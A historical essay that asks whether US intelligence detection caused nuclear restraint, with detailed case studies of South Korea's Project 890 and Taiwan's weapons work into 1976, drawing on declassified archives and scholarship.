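# Did Nuclear Restraint Depend on Intelligence Detection?

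## What is in dispute, and what would it mean for restraint to depend on detection?

Nuclear restraint means not having nuclear weapons despite being able to build them. Some states never started a weapons programme (abstention), while others stopped a programme or gave up finished weapons (reversal). Scholars have argued for decades about why restraint is so common. The usual answer is that most governments did not want the bomb enough. Another is that some governments wanted it, worked on it in secret, and stopped because the United States found out.

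Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts their combined inventory at about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. A tenth state, South Africa, built six warheads and later dismantled them. Officials once expected far more nuclear states. At a press conference on March 21, 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that without a test ban there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, and that a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25 (HistoryCentral transcript). Carl Robichaud, in the magazine *Asterisk*, traces this forecast to a secret study by Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, which named eight states that might have the bomb by 1973. Four of them (Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany) never built it.

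Kennedy's error was common. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed six decades of forecasts and found them far too pessimistic, especially those by independent experts rather than intelligence agencies. Early forecasters assumed that states would build the bomb once they had the technology, and gave too little weight to whether they intended to. They were better at identifying which states might do so, and every state that acquired the bomb had been named in at least one earlier forecast.

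The number of states that could build nuclear weapons but have not depends on how capability is defined. Hymans (2006), in *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation*, estimated that only about a fifth of the states that could have built nuclear weapons had done so. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, counted 33 countries that have at some time run plants able to make the explosive material for a bomb, though some of those plants were no bigger than a laboratory. Sagan (2010) thought the search for a single measure of nuclear capability was quixotic. By either Hymans's or Fuhrmann's count, most states with the means to build nuclear weapons do not have them.

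### The demand-side explanation and the challenge to it

If states had the means to build nuclear weapons but did not, motive is a natural explanation. The demand-side explanation holds that restraint comes mainly from what states themselves want. Robichaud writes that the vast majority weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the bomb and decided against it.

Its supporters disagree about why states don't want the bomb. In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) argue that a state wants the bomb only if the gain in security outweighs the drawbacks, so a state with peaceful neighbours or a dependable ally may not want it. They quote a Brazilian navy minister: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." A second explanation, which Hymans credits to the political scientist Etel Solingen, is that politicians' views on the bomb depend on their domestic coalitions.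 Those who want their country open to the world tend to reject the bomb, while those who want it closed are more likely to consider it. Hymans's own explanation is based on leaders' identities. He argues that few leaders combine fear of an enemy with enough national pride to want the bomb. According to the explanation based on norms, most governments want to be seen as good international citizens, which means not building nuclear arsenals.

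Some of these variants conflict. Hymans blames the bad forecasts on reasoning from threats, while *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* argues that security concerns underlie the domestic and normative motives. But all four place the cause of restraint inside the state.

The explanation has a good argument from timing on its side. Technical capacity spread widely long before 1997, when international inspectors first obtained serious powers, and yet the wave of new nuclear states never came. Hymans concludes that controls on technology cannot explain why so few states have the bomb. Numbers help too. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, lists 28 countries that had power reactors, finished or under construction, and never pursued a weapon between 1945 and 2009. (In the datasets, pursuit means important steps towards a weapon,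 such as a cabinet decision; exploration means serious consideration without such steps. Four of the 28 explored.)

Although inspectors were weak, the United States also had an intelligence service, and some of its allies depended on it for their security. *Nuclear U-Turns* (Hersman and Peters, 2006) describes how South Korea and Taiwan, two of the most important reversals of the Cold War, gave up secret weapons work after the United States discovered it and applied heavy pressure. Both had a motive to seek weapons, since each faced an enemy that threatened its survival. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World* (2020) likewise lists tough penalties for those who get caught among the main barriers to proliferation, along with treaties and American security commitments.

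The demand-side explanation is worth disputing only if it means that the state's own motives would have produced restraint with nobody watching. A leader who gives in to a threat has also weighed costs and benefits, so an explanation broad enough to include him would cover every case of restraint. The distinction matters beyond nuclear history because Robichaud cites leaders who chose not to pursue capabilities within their reach as evidence that norms matter for artificial intelligence. How strongly their choices support that lesson depends on how many of them would have chosen the same way unobserved.

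### What there is to find

A state that wants a deliverable bomb must obtain fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), make a weapon from it, and fit the weapon to a missile or another carrier. Obtaining the material is by far the hardest part, as Fuhrmann explains.

Plutonium forms in reactors as uranium fuel burns. It stays in the used fuel, mixed with highly radioactive waste, until someone separates it chemically, which is called reprocessing. Reactors that use heavy water or graphite suit a weapons programme best, though Miller notes that ordinary power reactors also produce usable plutonium. The uranium route needs no reactor. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power stations and to around 90 per cent for a typical weapon.

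Both processes have civilian uses. Reprocessing can recycle reactor fuel, and an enrichment plant that makes fuel can also make bomb material. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, estimates that a state with either kind of plant is perhaps a few months from a bomb. Buying such a plant therefore attracts notice, especially if the buyer has only a few reactors and could buy its fuel more cheaply abroad.

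The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, does not forbid these plants. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the accounting and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, Article 4 guarantees their right to peaceful nuclear technology, which can include enrichment and reprocessing. A member can come very close to a weapon without breaking the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

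Safeguards can also miss hidden nuclear work. Under a basic agreement, the state declares its materials and facilities, and inspectors check what it has declared. This weakness became clear after the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq's hidden programme came to light. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, but only in states that accept it. The IAEA (2025) counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, 144 of which also had the protocol in force. Even with the protocol, the agency can take time to reach a conclusion about all of a state's nuclear material. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states, but for another 61 with the protocol in force, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared.

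### How outsiders learn of secret work

Detection means outsiders learning of secret weapons work by any route. Inspectors are one of several routes, and for most of the Cold War they were not the best. Hersman and Peters mention informants, diplomats and visiting specialists. The CIA had sources among South Korea's nuclear physicists, the American embassy in Taiwan noticed purchases of uranium and equipment that no open research explained, and visitors from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory confirmed what others suspected. Suppliers know what a customer has asked for, and satellites can watch reactors and research centres because they are large and don't move. Sometimes a leader hints in public that his country could build a bomb.

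Civilian nuclear power makes most kinds of detection easier. A country with an energy programme buys regularly from foreign firms, has fixed sites and known scientists for spies to watch, and usually has inspectors on site. Miller argues that such programmes therefore restrain proliferation politically even as they make it technically easier. The 28 countries with reactors and no weapons programme are good evidence of weak demand, but they were also among the easiest countries to watch. A government that wanted to keep a weapons programme secret would do better to avoid power reactors and to use enrichment rather than reprocessing, since enrichment is easier to hide.

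Detection usually happens in stages. An odd purchase raises suspicion, a source supports it, and an agency reaches a judgement, perhaps a year or more later. The discovery date in a history book is often when somebody became sure enough to act.

### What detection could do, and what it needs

Detection can end a nuclear programme when outsiders discover it and make the state stop. It can keep a programme stopped when continued monitoring makes a restart too risky. It can also deter leaders from starting a programme, because they expect that outsiders would discover and punish it.

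Discovery can lead a state to stop only if outsiders get evidence good enough to act on before the state has a bomb, and are willing to act on it. That means caring more about the weapon than about whatever else they want from the state. American officials had reasons to worry even about friendly states' weapons. In 1965 the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, a panel advising President Lyndon Johnson, judged that new nuclear forces would threaten American security whether or not their owners were friendly, and recommended using influence on individual countries that were considering weapons.

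An outside power that is willing to act can do little without leverage, meaning something it can withhold or threaten. Outside powers have used troops, arms, loans and trade, as well as reactor fuel, which few countries make. When Miller counted, 31 countries ran nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Between enemies, the leverage is usually the threat of attack. Debs and Monteiro argue that such a threat is credible only if the attacker would be worse off living with the other side's bomb than fighting a war.

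Finally, the state has to comply by stopping the work, not just moving it to another building. If any step in this chain fails, the programme survives. American intelligence learned of Israel's weapons programme within a few years of its start, but Israel still built the bomb.

Keeping a programme stopped requires the same chain to hold for decades. The evidence needed is now evidence of a restart, and leverage can weaken as the state grows richer or finds other suppliers. Both South Korea and Taiwan returned to weapons-related work after their first reversals. Hersman and Peters list "the belief that no one is watching" among the things that could change policy in either country.

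Deterrence works through expectations, so leaders need only believe that the links exist. A government that overrates foreign intelligence may abstain for fear of discovery, even if it would never have been discovered. Debs and Monteiro allow for a milder version, in which a state drops its nuclear efforts because it fears attack. They add that no state under a credible threat of attack has yet kept its programme hidden until the bomb was ready. That record gives leaders some reason for fear, but it does not show how many were afraid. When deterrence succeeds, there is no secret plant to discover, and from outside the result looks the same as a lack of interest.

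### The counterfactual test

The way to separate detection from other causes is to ask whether, and when, a state that stopped its nuclear work would have stopped if nobody outside had known of the work but its enemies, allies, budget, technical troubles and domestic politics had been the same. The question takes a different form for each role of detection.

| Role of detection | What it requires | The counterfactual question |
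|---|---|---|
| Triggering a stop | Discovery, followed by pressure the state cannot afford to resist | Would the state have stopped, and when, had nobody known? |
| Keeping a programme stopped | Continued monitoring and a threat that stays believable | Would the work have resumed had nobody been watching? |
| Deterring a start | Leaders who expect discovery and punishment | Would the state have started had it been sure of secrecy? |

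The order of events alone is not enough to answer these questions. Programmes run for years and many people look for them, so most will be discovered before they end, whatever ends them. Most do end, and Debs and Monteiro count more than a dozen states that had a military nuclear programme but never built a weapon. If nearly all of these programmes were discovered, then nearly all "stopped after discovery", including any that were already about to end because of cost or lack of interest.

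Other possible causes of restraint tend to coincide with outside pressure. A power that threatens an ally often reassures it in the same month, and the reassurance may be what persuades the ally to stop. Leaders die, and their successors have other plans. A government may even want its program to be noticed so that it can offer to stop in exchange for something. Fuhrmann describes allies who raise the prospect of a bomb to extract a firmer American commitment; in 1973 Spain gave Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, a study showing how quickly it could build one.

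The historical record also tends to overstate the role of detection, because a secret programme that was abandoned before outsiders noticed may not appear in any dataset, whereas one that the CIA detected is documented. Sagan (2011), in *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, warns that the lists of weapons programmes are of uncertain accuracy and completeness. But the record can understate the role of detection too. A state that stopped before it was found may have stopped because it expected to be found, and a government that yielded to threats has good reason to claim afterwards that it chose freely.

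Some evidence can nevertheless help show whether a government would have stopped without outside pressure. If it was still placing orders and hiring staff in the week the threat arrived, it was probably not about to stop. If work resumed whenever the pressure eased, the government still wanted a bomb after halting the programme. Internal records that discuss foreign reactions are better evidence than speeches about peace. Where such evidence is missing, either conclusion is plausible.

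When a program would have stopped without detection matters as much as whether it would have stopped. If discovery only brought the stop forward by two years, it would have mattered little in South Korea in 1975, since a weapon was still several years off. In Taiwan in 1988, according to Hersman and Peters, American intelligence officers thought a weapons capability was one to two years away, so Taiwan might have reached it before stopping.

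## Did South Korea stop because the United States found out?

In January 1976 South Korea gave up buying a French reprocessing plant, and in December President Park Chung-hee suspended Project 890, the secret weapons programme that was to use the plant's plutonium. American officials had suspected a weapons programme since 1974. Their records of the affair are plentiful but Park's are not, so what the Americans knew and did is much clearer than what Park was thinking. Park's intelligence chief killed him in October 1979, and Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, warns that there may be no inside record of his nuclear decisions.

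### Park's motives and Project 890

South Korea depended on American troops, but from 1968 Park had reason to doubt he could rely on them. In January of that year North Korean commandos attacked his residence, the Blue House, and days later North Korea seized the American ship *Pueblo*. Washington spent a year negotiating for the crew. In early 1970 President Richard Nixon's administration decided, over Park's strong objections, to withdraw a division, 20,000 of the 63,000 American soldiers in South Korea. Burr cites the historian Se Young Jang, who calls that withdrawal a major catalyst of Park's nuclear decision. *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* (Hayes, Moon and Bruce, 2011) ranks Nixon's approach to China first among the causes, because he made it without consulting Seoul. In 1973 Henry Kissinger told the South Korean foreign minister that his country basically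 had to build up its own forces and rely on itself.

Anti-nuclear norms did not restrain Park much either. South Korea had no strong anti-nuclear movement, partly because Koreans believed that the atomic bomb had been decisive in defeating Japan, their former colonial ruler. In the early 1970s, South Korea was therefore unlikely to hold back from nuclear weapons for reasons of its own.

The Agency for Defense Development, under the defence ministry, split Project 890 among three teams and kept them apart. One worked on missiles, one on nuclear warheads and one on chemical warheads. The nuclear team had about fifty scientists and technicians, and the missile team grew to more than 250 by mid-1976. The missile engineers were rebuilding the American Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missile to hit ground targets up to 350 kilometres away.

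The sources give different dates for the start of South Korea's weapons programme. Burr dates Project 890 to the early 1970s. In a secret report of June 1978, quoted by Hayes and colleagues, the CIA wrote that ministers discussed nuclear weapons from 1969, a lone physicist worked on a design from 1972 with the help of an explosives technician, and Park authorised the warhead work only in December 1974. These dates are compatible if they mark different steps. In the datasets' terms, South Korea was exploring a weapon by 1972 and pursuing one by the end of 1974.

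Even then, the CIA thought Park had not decided to build bombs. He wanted the capacity to build them, as a "precautionary measure carrying a tolerable level of risk". His staff did not count on permanent secrecy. They had noticed that the United States kept giving Israel military aid despite suspicions about its nuclear work, and they concluded that Washington would eventually tolerate a Korean capability too. The risk of being found out did not deter Park's government because it expected the punishment to be mild.

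### How Washington learned

The first warning came in July 1974, when the outgoing American ambassador, Philip Habib, reported a "visceral feeling" at the embassy that most of South Korea's senior defence planners wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons eventually. He based this on conversations with diplomats, a newspaper editorial and a general impression that the Koreans were becoming more independent in defence. A foreign ministry official had also said that the defence ministry and the Korean intelligence service opposed ratifying the NPT. The American mission to the IAEA replied that Korean experts were looking at reprocessing technology in Western Europe. Canada's ambassador in Seoul then told his new American counterpart, Richard Sneider, that the Koreans were anxious to buy a research reactor similar to the one that had produced the plutonium for India's nuclear test that May.

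Park supplied some of the most damaging evidence. In November 1974 Kissinger's aide Winston Lord co-signed an "alert report", a new kind of memorandum meant to flag problems six to nine months ahead. According to the report, Park had told Korean journalists that he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977, and had told an industrial conference that he wanted long-range missiles to retaliate against North Korea. The report added that Seoul was negotiating with France for a reprocessing plant, and estimated that South Korea could have weapons by 1980 if it broke its safeguards obligations. If the CIA's later dating is right, Washington had this warning a month before Park authorised the warhead design.

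France confirmed the sale during talks about rules for nuclear exports, when the French diplomat Xavier de Nazelle told Fred Iklé, the head of the American arms control agency, that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea. The Koreans did not hide the purchase either. An official named Yun, answering a question, told the American ambassador that South Korea had recently contracted for a French pilot plant, according to a telegram published by the National Security Archive.

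The purpose of the purchases remained secret. In a highly classified telegram, the embassy set out its evidence and found a "strong presumption" that the government had begun the first phases of a weapons programme. The National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear Part II* (2017) credits a CIA officer, Richard Lawless, with discovering the programme in early 1975. American officials already suspected one by then, so Lawless probably showed what the purchases were for. On 3 March 1975 a memorandum from the National Security Council (1975), the president's foreign policy staff, recorded the conclusion that South Korea was in the initial stages of developing a weapon. The United States learned of the programme mostly through talk and South Korea's purchases abroad. Inspectors and satellites play no part in Burr's account of the discovery.

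Officials were less sure how soon South Korea could build a nuclear weapon. On 24 January 1975 several agencies finished a joint study, the CIA's *South Korean Capabilities for Nuclear Weapons Development* (1975). The State Department soon told its embassy that, according to this study, South Korea could have nuclear weapons and missiles within ten years. But the study, which the CIA released with cuts in 2024, judged that South Korea could not produce a device in less than ten years, so the State Department had treated the shortest plausible time almost as a forecast.

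According to the same paper, money would not be a serious obstacle. A small programme, making one or two weapons a year, would cost about $200 million over the decade before its first test, while South Korea planned to spend about $1 billion on defence in 1975 alone. The main constraint was technology. In the paper's scenarios, the Koreans would build their own reactor and separation plant outside safeguards, and in one, their copy of a Canadian reactor would not be ready until mid-1987. Buying a separation plant from France would remove part of that difficulty.

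### The campaign against the French plant

In March 1975 the State Department told the embassy that it aimed to discourage the Korean effort and keep sensitive technology out of the country. Sneider agreed with this aim but advised against "pussy-footing" and recommended a direct, early and firm approach.

Before Washington asked Seoul to give up the reprocessing plant, it had limited the fuel the plant could process and knew that the seller would not resist. It got Seoul to accept a US veto over reprocessing any fuel used in American-supplied reactors, and Canada insisted on a similar right for the reactor it was selling. Bertrand Goldschmidt, France's representative at the IAEA, said that there was little money in reprocessing sales and that France would not object if the Koreans cancelled, provided they compensated the French company, Saint-Gobain.

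South Korea had meanwhile ratified the NPT, in April 1975, and accounts of the reason differ. Canadian diplomats told the embassy that Park had agreed largely because of their pressure over the reactor sale. They had an interest in taking the credit, and Sneider had also been pressing for ratification. Burr says only that Canadian pressure was part of the reason. Park may also have wanted easier access to nuclear technology. In *Korean Reprocessing*, a memorandum sent to Kissinger that November, after Habib had returned to Washington, Habib and Lord (1975) wrote that many had expected ratification to make it easier for countries such as Iran and South Korea to get the full range of peaceful nuclear technology. Canadian pressure is the best documented of these reasons, but how much each one mattered is unknown. Park could have ratified for any of them and still wanted a weapon, and American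 intelligence saw no sign that he had changed his orders.

In June 1975 Park told the *Washington Post* that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost the American nuclear umbrella. The State Department had settled on its objective three months earlier, so *Falling-out of nuclear suppliers* (2024) can be only partly right in presenting the heavy American pressure as a response to this interview. The State Department also noted in a telegram that two members of Congress remained keenly concerned, although they had agreed to postpone hearings on a loan for Kori-2, a second American reactor in South Korea.

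Some officials in Washington did not want a confrontation. In July, Lodal and Elliott of the National Security Council staff briefed Kissinger in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*. They pointed out that South Korea's basic incentives to develop a weapon would remain even if the deal collapsed, and offered the alternative of relying on the NPT and safeguards. Kissinger hesitated for some weeks, then approved the approach to Seoul.

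Sneider made the request in August. *Your Meetings with the French and Canadian Ambassadors on Korean Reprocessing* (Lord and Miller, 1975), a set of briefing points prepared that December, shows that he did not reveal what Washington suspected. The two sides therefore argued about economics and fairness. Korean officials called the plant a learning tool and asked why the Americans objected to it when Japan was buying a much larger one. They also offered to let American technicians in.

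By September Sneider was less inclined to take a firm line. In a telegram to the State Department (1975) he wrote that the Koreans were "flirting with first stages" of a nuclear capability and were a long way from getting one. He thought Americans could monitor the plant and would have other chances to stop a weapon later. He also reported that senior officials were so afraid of Park's reaction that they had not yet told him of the American request.

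On 8 September the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, refused to cancel. In October Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, told the Korean ambassador that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs. The ambassador called the point "devastating" and conceded that his government might have to cancel if Washington insisted, but Lho refused again on 23 October.

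These refusals are the best evidence of what Seoul would have done if left alone. Sneider had already warned that the Kori-2 loan was at risk. Habib and Lord thought Park had been directly involved in the decision and saw signs that his government was moving ahead with the French. They suspected that he was partly bluffing and that he expected Washington to back down. He may also have hoped to buy reactors from France if the Americans withdrew.

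Their memorandum recommended pressing harder. The main threat was to withdraw a request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2, which was serious for a country that planned to get between 25 and 40 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. The plan excluded threats to the security relationship. The State Department's bureau for science and the environment objected that the intelligence was ambiguous, since Park might want a bomb as soon as possible or only the means to build one later. The bureau also thought it was unclear how hard the United States could legitimately push an NPT member over a small plant with a plausible civilian use. It was willing to accept the plant with special inspections.

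Kissinger sided with Habib and Lord on 2 December. On 10 December, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Sneider told the deputy prime minister that the purchase would have "very adverse implications". A Korean vice minister then asked how much peaceful nuclear help the United States would offer. In a telegram of 19 December (State Department, *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing*, 1975), Kissinger wrote that the question might mean Seoul was reconsidering, but might also be an attempt to extract more American commitments. He told Sneider to go directly to Park if the government did not cancel, and preferred not to specify any help until Seoul had promised to abandon the plant.

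By 14 January 1976 the deputy prime minister was telling Sneider that his government had come a "long way" towards cancelling. According to the telegram, which the State Department (1976) forwarded to its embassy in Ottawa, the Koreans had until 26 January to sign the Canadian reactor agreement and feared that Canada would refuse if the French contract had not been cancelled. The science minister had also come to accept that reprocessing was prohibitively expensive, as the Americans had argued for months. Seoul ended the French deal that month. Yoon (2008), in *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons*, reports that South Korean foreign ministry files attribute the decision to strong American opposition. Kissinger later agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's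 Nuclear Ambitions*.

### Why Project 890 stopped too

Park's weapons programme continued after he gave up a purchase under pressure, and Project 890 lasted another eleven months. By May 1976 its engineers had nearly finished the initial design of the improved missile, and around the middle of the year they tested rocket motors successfully. The government also set up a new institute that year to take over reprocessing work.

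Park suspended the programme in December, after American officials had warned senior figures in the Blue House and the cabinet that it endangered the alliance. This was a much more serious threat than the one Habib and Lord had proposed a year earlier. Hayes and colleagues add that in early 1976 the American military had threatened to end support for South Korea's nuclear power programme.

The CIA's 1978 report gives reasons other than American detection. Its analysts wrote that Park's willingness to suspend the project was "strongly conditioned" by the poor performance of the Agency for Defense Development and by the lack of any immediate need for nuclear weapons. They described the warhead team as quarrelsome and technically incompetent, and it had apparently made little progress. The Korean agency exaggerated its abilities in order to get money, and nobody had written a study of the arguments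 for and against having nuclear weapons.

The CIA's two reasons help explain why Park gave in, but they do not show that he would have stopped in 1976 without the threats. A failing project is easier to give up than a successful one, and Park might have resisted longer had his designers been close to a working warhead. But American pressure had caused part of the project's trouble by closing off its most promising source of plutonium and restricting the missile technology it could buy. Park also responded to the South Korean agency's failings by putting it under tighter control, which suggests that he wanted better work from it. The lack of an immediate need for a bomb in 1976 does not explain why he changed his mind, because he had no such need when he started the work as a precaution.

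Hayes and colleagues argue that Park backed off in 1976 primarily because the United States had demonstrated its commitment to defend him. In June 1975 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, said publicly that the United States was ready to use nuclear weapons against North Korea. He met Park on 27 August, and they agreed that their forces could handle a northern attack without nuclear weapons. American generals adopted a war plan that called for a quick offensive northwards. In August 1976, North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at Panmunjom, on the border, in a clash over a tree that blocked the view. In a response that exceeded Park's expectations, the United States sent warships and flew B-52 bombers on daily practice runs while its troops cut the tree down.

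Reassurance does not fit the timing of the French plant's cancellation well. Park's government refused to cancel the plant twelve days after he met Schlesinger, and refused again in October. It then gave in seven months before the show of force at Panmunjom. Reassurance fits the December decision better, though Hayes and colleagues say that Panmunjom worked in combination with the threat to nuclear power. They also credit the joint military command created in 1978, which came too late to have caused either stop but may have helped to prevent a restart.

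### Carter and the return of the missile work

The suspension of the missile programme lasted nine months. On 26 January 1977, within a week of taking office, President Jimmy Carter ordered a plan to withdraw American nuclear weapons from South Korea. He also intended to bring ground troops home. Both Park and Carter's advisers resisted the drawdown, according to the History News Network's *Carter documents show how the US reacted*. In May, South Korean officials and newspapers began to talk openly about nuclear weapons. In September, the month the first 1,000 American soldiers left, Park's government told the missile engineers to resume work on the longer-range Nike Hercules. Test firings began in April 1978.

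As far as the CIA could tell, South Korea did not resume its nuclear weapons work. In June 1978 the agency's analysts reported that a careful search had found no evidence of weapons design, attempts to acquire enrichment or reprocessing, stockpiled fissile material or work on making a weapon. The former warhead designers were working on conventional explosives, a skill that would still be useful if the nuclear programme resumed. The CIA interpreted South Korea's public talk of nuclear weapons in 1977 partly as an attempt to make Carter reconsider withdrawing US troops. This threat was easier to believe because Washington had already found a real programme.

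Carter's withdrawal plan also weakened the threat that had stopped Project 890, because an ally that was already leaving had less to withhold. CIA analysts warned in August 1977 that withdrawing all American nuclear weapons would make Park more determined to become militarily self-reliant, and that a rupture over the nuclear issue could lead him to restart the weapons programme. Yet the restraint on plutonium held. The Americans had blocked foreign suppliers from selling South Korea a reprocessing plant, the United States and Canada could veto the reprocessing of fuel they had supplied, and the CIA thought that diverting even a few fuel assemblies carried a high risk of detection. Carter abandoned the plan in 1979, after withdrawing about 1,500 soldiers.

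In 1981 Park's successor, Chun Doo-hwan, shrank the nuclear research institute and scrapped what was left of the missile and nuclear weapons programmes. He had seized power in a coup and badly wanted the support of the new US president, Ronald Reagan, whose policy also gave him less reason to fear that the United States would abandon South Korea.

### What discovery changed

South Korea very probably lost the French reprocessing plant because the United States discovered its weapons programme. The purchase could hardly have stayed secret, and Washington would have disliked it even without that discovery, since it opposed such plants in general after the Indian test. But that opposition had not stopped West Germany from agreeing to sell one to Brazil. Officials who wanted to press Seoul harder cited the intelligence on its weapons programme, while those who doubted that intelligence were ready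 to settle for inspections. Without the intelligence, South Korea would most likely have received a plant under safeguards, with Project 890 in place to use its plutonium. Nothing in Park's conduct up to October 1975 suggests that he was about to cancel the purchase of his own accord.

The case that detection stopped Project 890 is weaker, though still good. Washington could threaten the alliance only because it knew about the programme, and Park suspended it after the threat. But the programme was in poor shape and Park felt safer by late 1976, so he might have let the warhead work lapse within a few years anyway. It is clearer that discovery determined when he stopped than that he would have continued without it.

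It is even harder to say whether detection prevented a South Korean bomb. The CIA's 1975 study implied that a weapon was unlikely before 1985, and even the more worried officials were thinking of the early 1980s. Park was dead by then, and Chun's need for American approval might have ended the programme anyway, though he would have found it harder to give up one with a working plutonium plant. His choice also depended partly on detection, because scrapping secret weapons work could please Washington only if Washington knew about the work.

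The programme was also easier to find than in many countries, because South Korea hosted American troops, trained many of its nuclear scientists in the United States and bought its equipment from America's allies. The United States needed leverage as well as knowledge to stop the programme. Seoul resisted for five months after the first request and gave in when its reactor finance was in immediate danger. Lodal and Elliott were right that the incentives would outlast the deal. The missile engineers were back at work within a year of the suspension, and South Korean scientists carried out undeclared nuclear experiments in 1982 and 2000.

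## Did Taiwan stop because the United States found out?

Taiwan's government gave way to American pressure over its nuclear work in 1973, 1976, 1977, 1978 and 1988, but most of the promises it made before 1988 did not last. It last stopped the work after Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear engineer who had been informing for the CIA, fled to the United States. As with South Korea, historians know the American side best, but Chang has described the programme from the inside.

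### A capability without an arsenal

Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists still held Taiwan after losing mainland China to the Communists in 1949, and a 1954 treaty committed the United States to defend it. When China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, Chiang told American officials that a single attack could wipe Taiwan out. According to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History*, the officials found him obsessed with the idea that American forces would not deter such an attack.

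Chiang gave the weapons work to the Chungshan institute, a military research centre. The Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), next door, was civilian in name but employed many army officers. The Americans heard of the effort as early as June 1966, when a history professor with friends in the security services told their embassy that Chiang himself was behind it and that a deputy defence minister had called it impractical. *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (Burr 1999) includes the embassy's report. Hersman and Peters write that the United States took almost nine years, until 1976, to uncover the programme, but only firm proof took that long.

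Taiwan also had opponents of the bomb. In 1967 the defence ministry proposed a $140 million plan that included a German reactor, and Chiang asked his science adviser, the physicist Wu Ta-you, to assess it. Wu persuaded Chiang that the plan would cost too much and lead to a confrontation with the United States. In *A Footnote to the History of Our Country's "Nuclear Energy" Policies* (1988), Wu wrote that his assessment still held. Some in the military later called him a traitor, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997).

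Wu's success is an example of restraint from inside the state, although his second argument assumed that the Americans would find out. But he stopped only one plan. In 1969 Taiwan bought a research reactor from Canada, the same model as the one that later supplied the plutonium for India's test. It began building a small reprocessing laboratory, a plutonium chemistry laboratory, and a fuel plant that could make twice as much fuel as the reactor needed. It also tried to buy a larger reprocessing plant from the United States, but the Nixon administration refused.

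Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972 and promised to withdraw American forces from Taiwan in stages. Later that year, the State Department asked the CIA how Taiwan might respond. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes the resulting Special National Intelligence Estimate, which concluded in November that Taiwan wanted the ability to make and test a nuclear device. The Canadian reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year, though Taiwan was unlikely to have a deliverable weapon before 1978.

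But the analysts doubted that Taiwan would go on to test a device or stockpile untested ones, because a bomb might provoke Beijing instead of deterring it, and Taiwan might lose the support of Japan and the United States. They expected the government to keep the option of building a bomb but go no further. Later evidence supports this forecast. *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (Farley, 2019) concludes that Taiwan wanted to be able to produce a device within a few months but had no specific intention of producing one.

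### Promises and renewed work, 1973 to 1978

The same month, a West German diplomat told the State Department that Taiwan was negotiating with a German firm over a reprocessing plant. American ambassadors protested in Bonn and Taipei. In February 1973 the firm withdrew under pressure from the West German foreign ministry. A day after the Americans learned of this, Taiwan's foreign minister, Shen Chang-huan, told them that his government had decided not to buy a plant. By then Taiwan had no seller, so the decision was poor evidence that it had changed its mind.

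In October the Americans learned that Taiwan was talking to Belgian and French firms instead. A team of American diplomats and atomic energy officials toured Taiwan's nuclear sites in November. They told Shen they had heard hints that some people in his government saw reprocessing as a way to keep a military option open, and warned him that American nuclear cooperation was at risk. Shen replied that Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea of a reprocessing plant and would limit itself to peaceful work. William Gleysteen, a diplomat on the team, wrote afterwards that he could not vouch for Shen's assurances. By the autumn of 1974 CIA analysts thought that Taiwan was running its nuclear programme "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a device in about five years.

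In the summer of 1976, American embassies in Europe reported signs that Taiwan was again negotiating for a reprocessing plant. Rudolf Rometsch, the head of safeguards at the IAEA, was then inspecting the Canadian reactor and the buildings around it, and his findings raised suspicions that INER was secretly reprocessing fuel. By September, the State Department believed it had conclusive evidence that INER was secretly trying to acquire the technology, and it demanded that no reprocessing take place on Taiwan. The United States also threatened its wider relations with Taiwan, including on security, according to Thinking Taiwan. It had further leverage as the main supplier of fuel for Taiwan's power reactors.

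On 12 September Taiwan promised in writing to have nothing more to do with reprocessing. The ambassador, Leonard Unger, then went to the premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, who had taken power after his father's death in 1975. Chiang tried to avoid the subject, but Unger got the specific assurance he wanted, and a few days later the cabinet publicly renounced nuclear weapons. In October Chiang offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and work anywhere in its nuclear programme, but Unger preferred visits by teams of experts.

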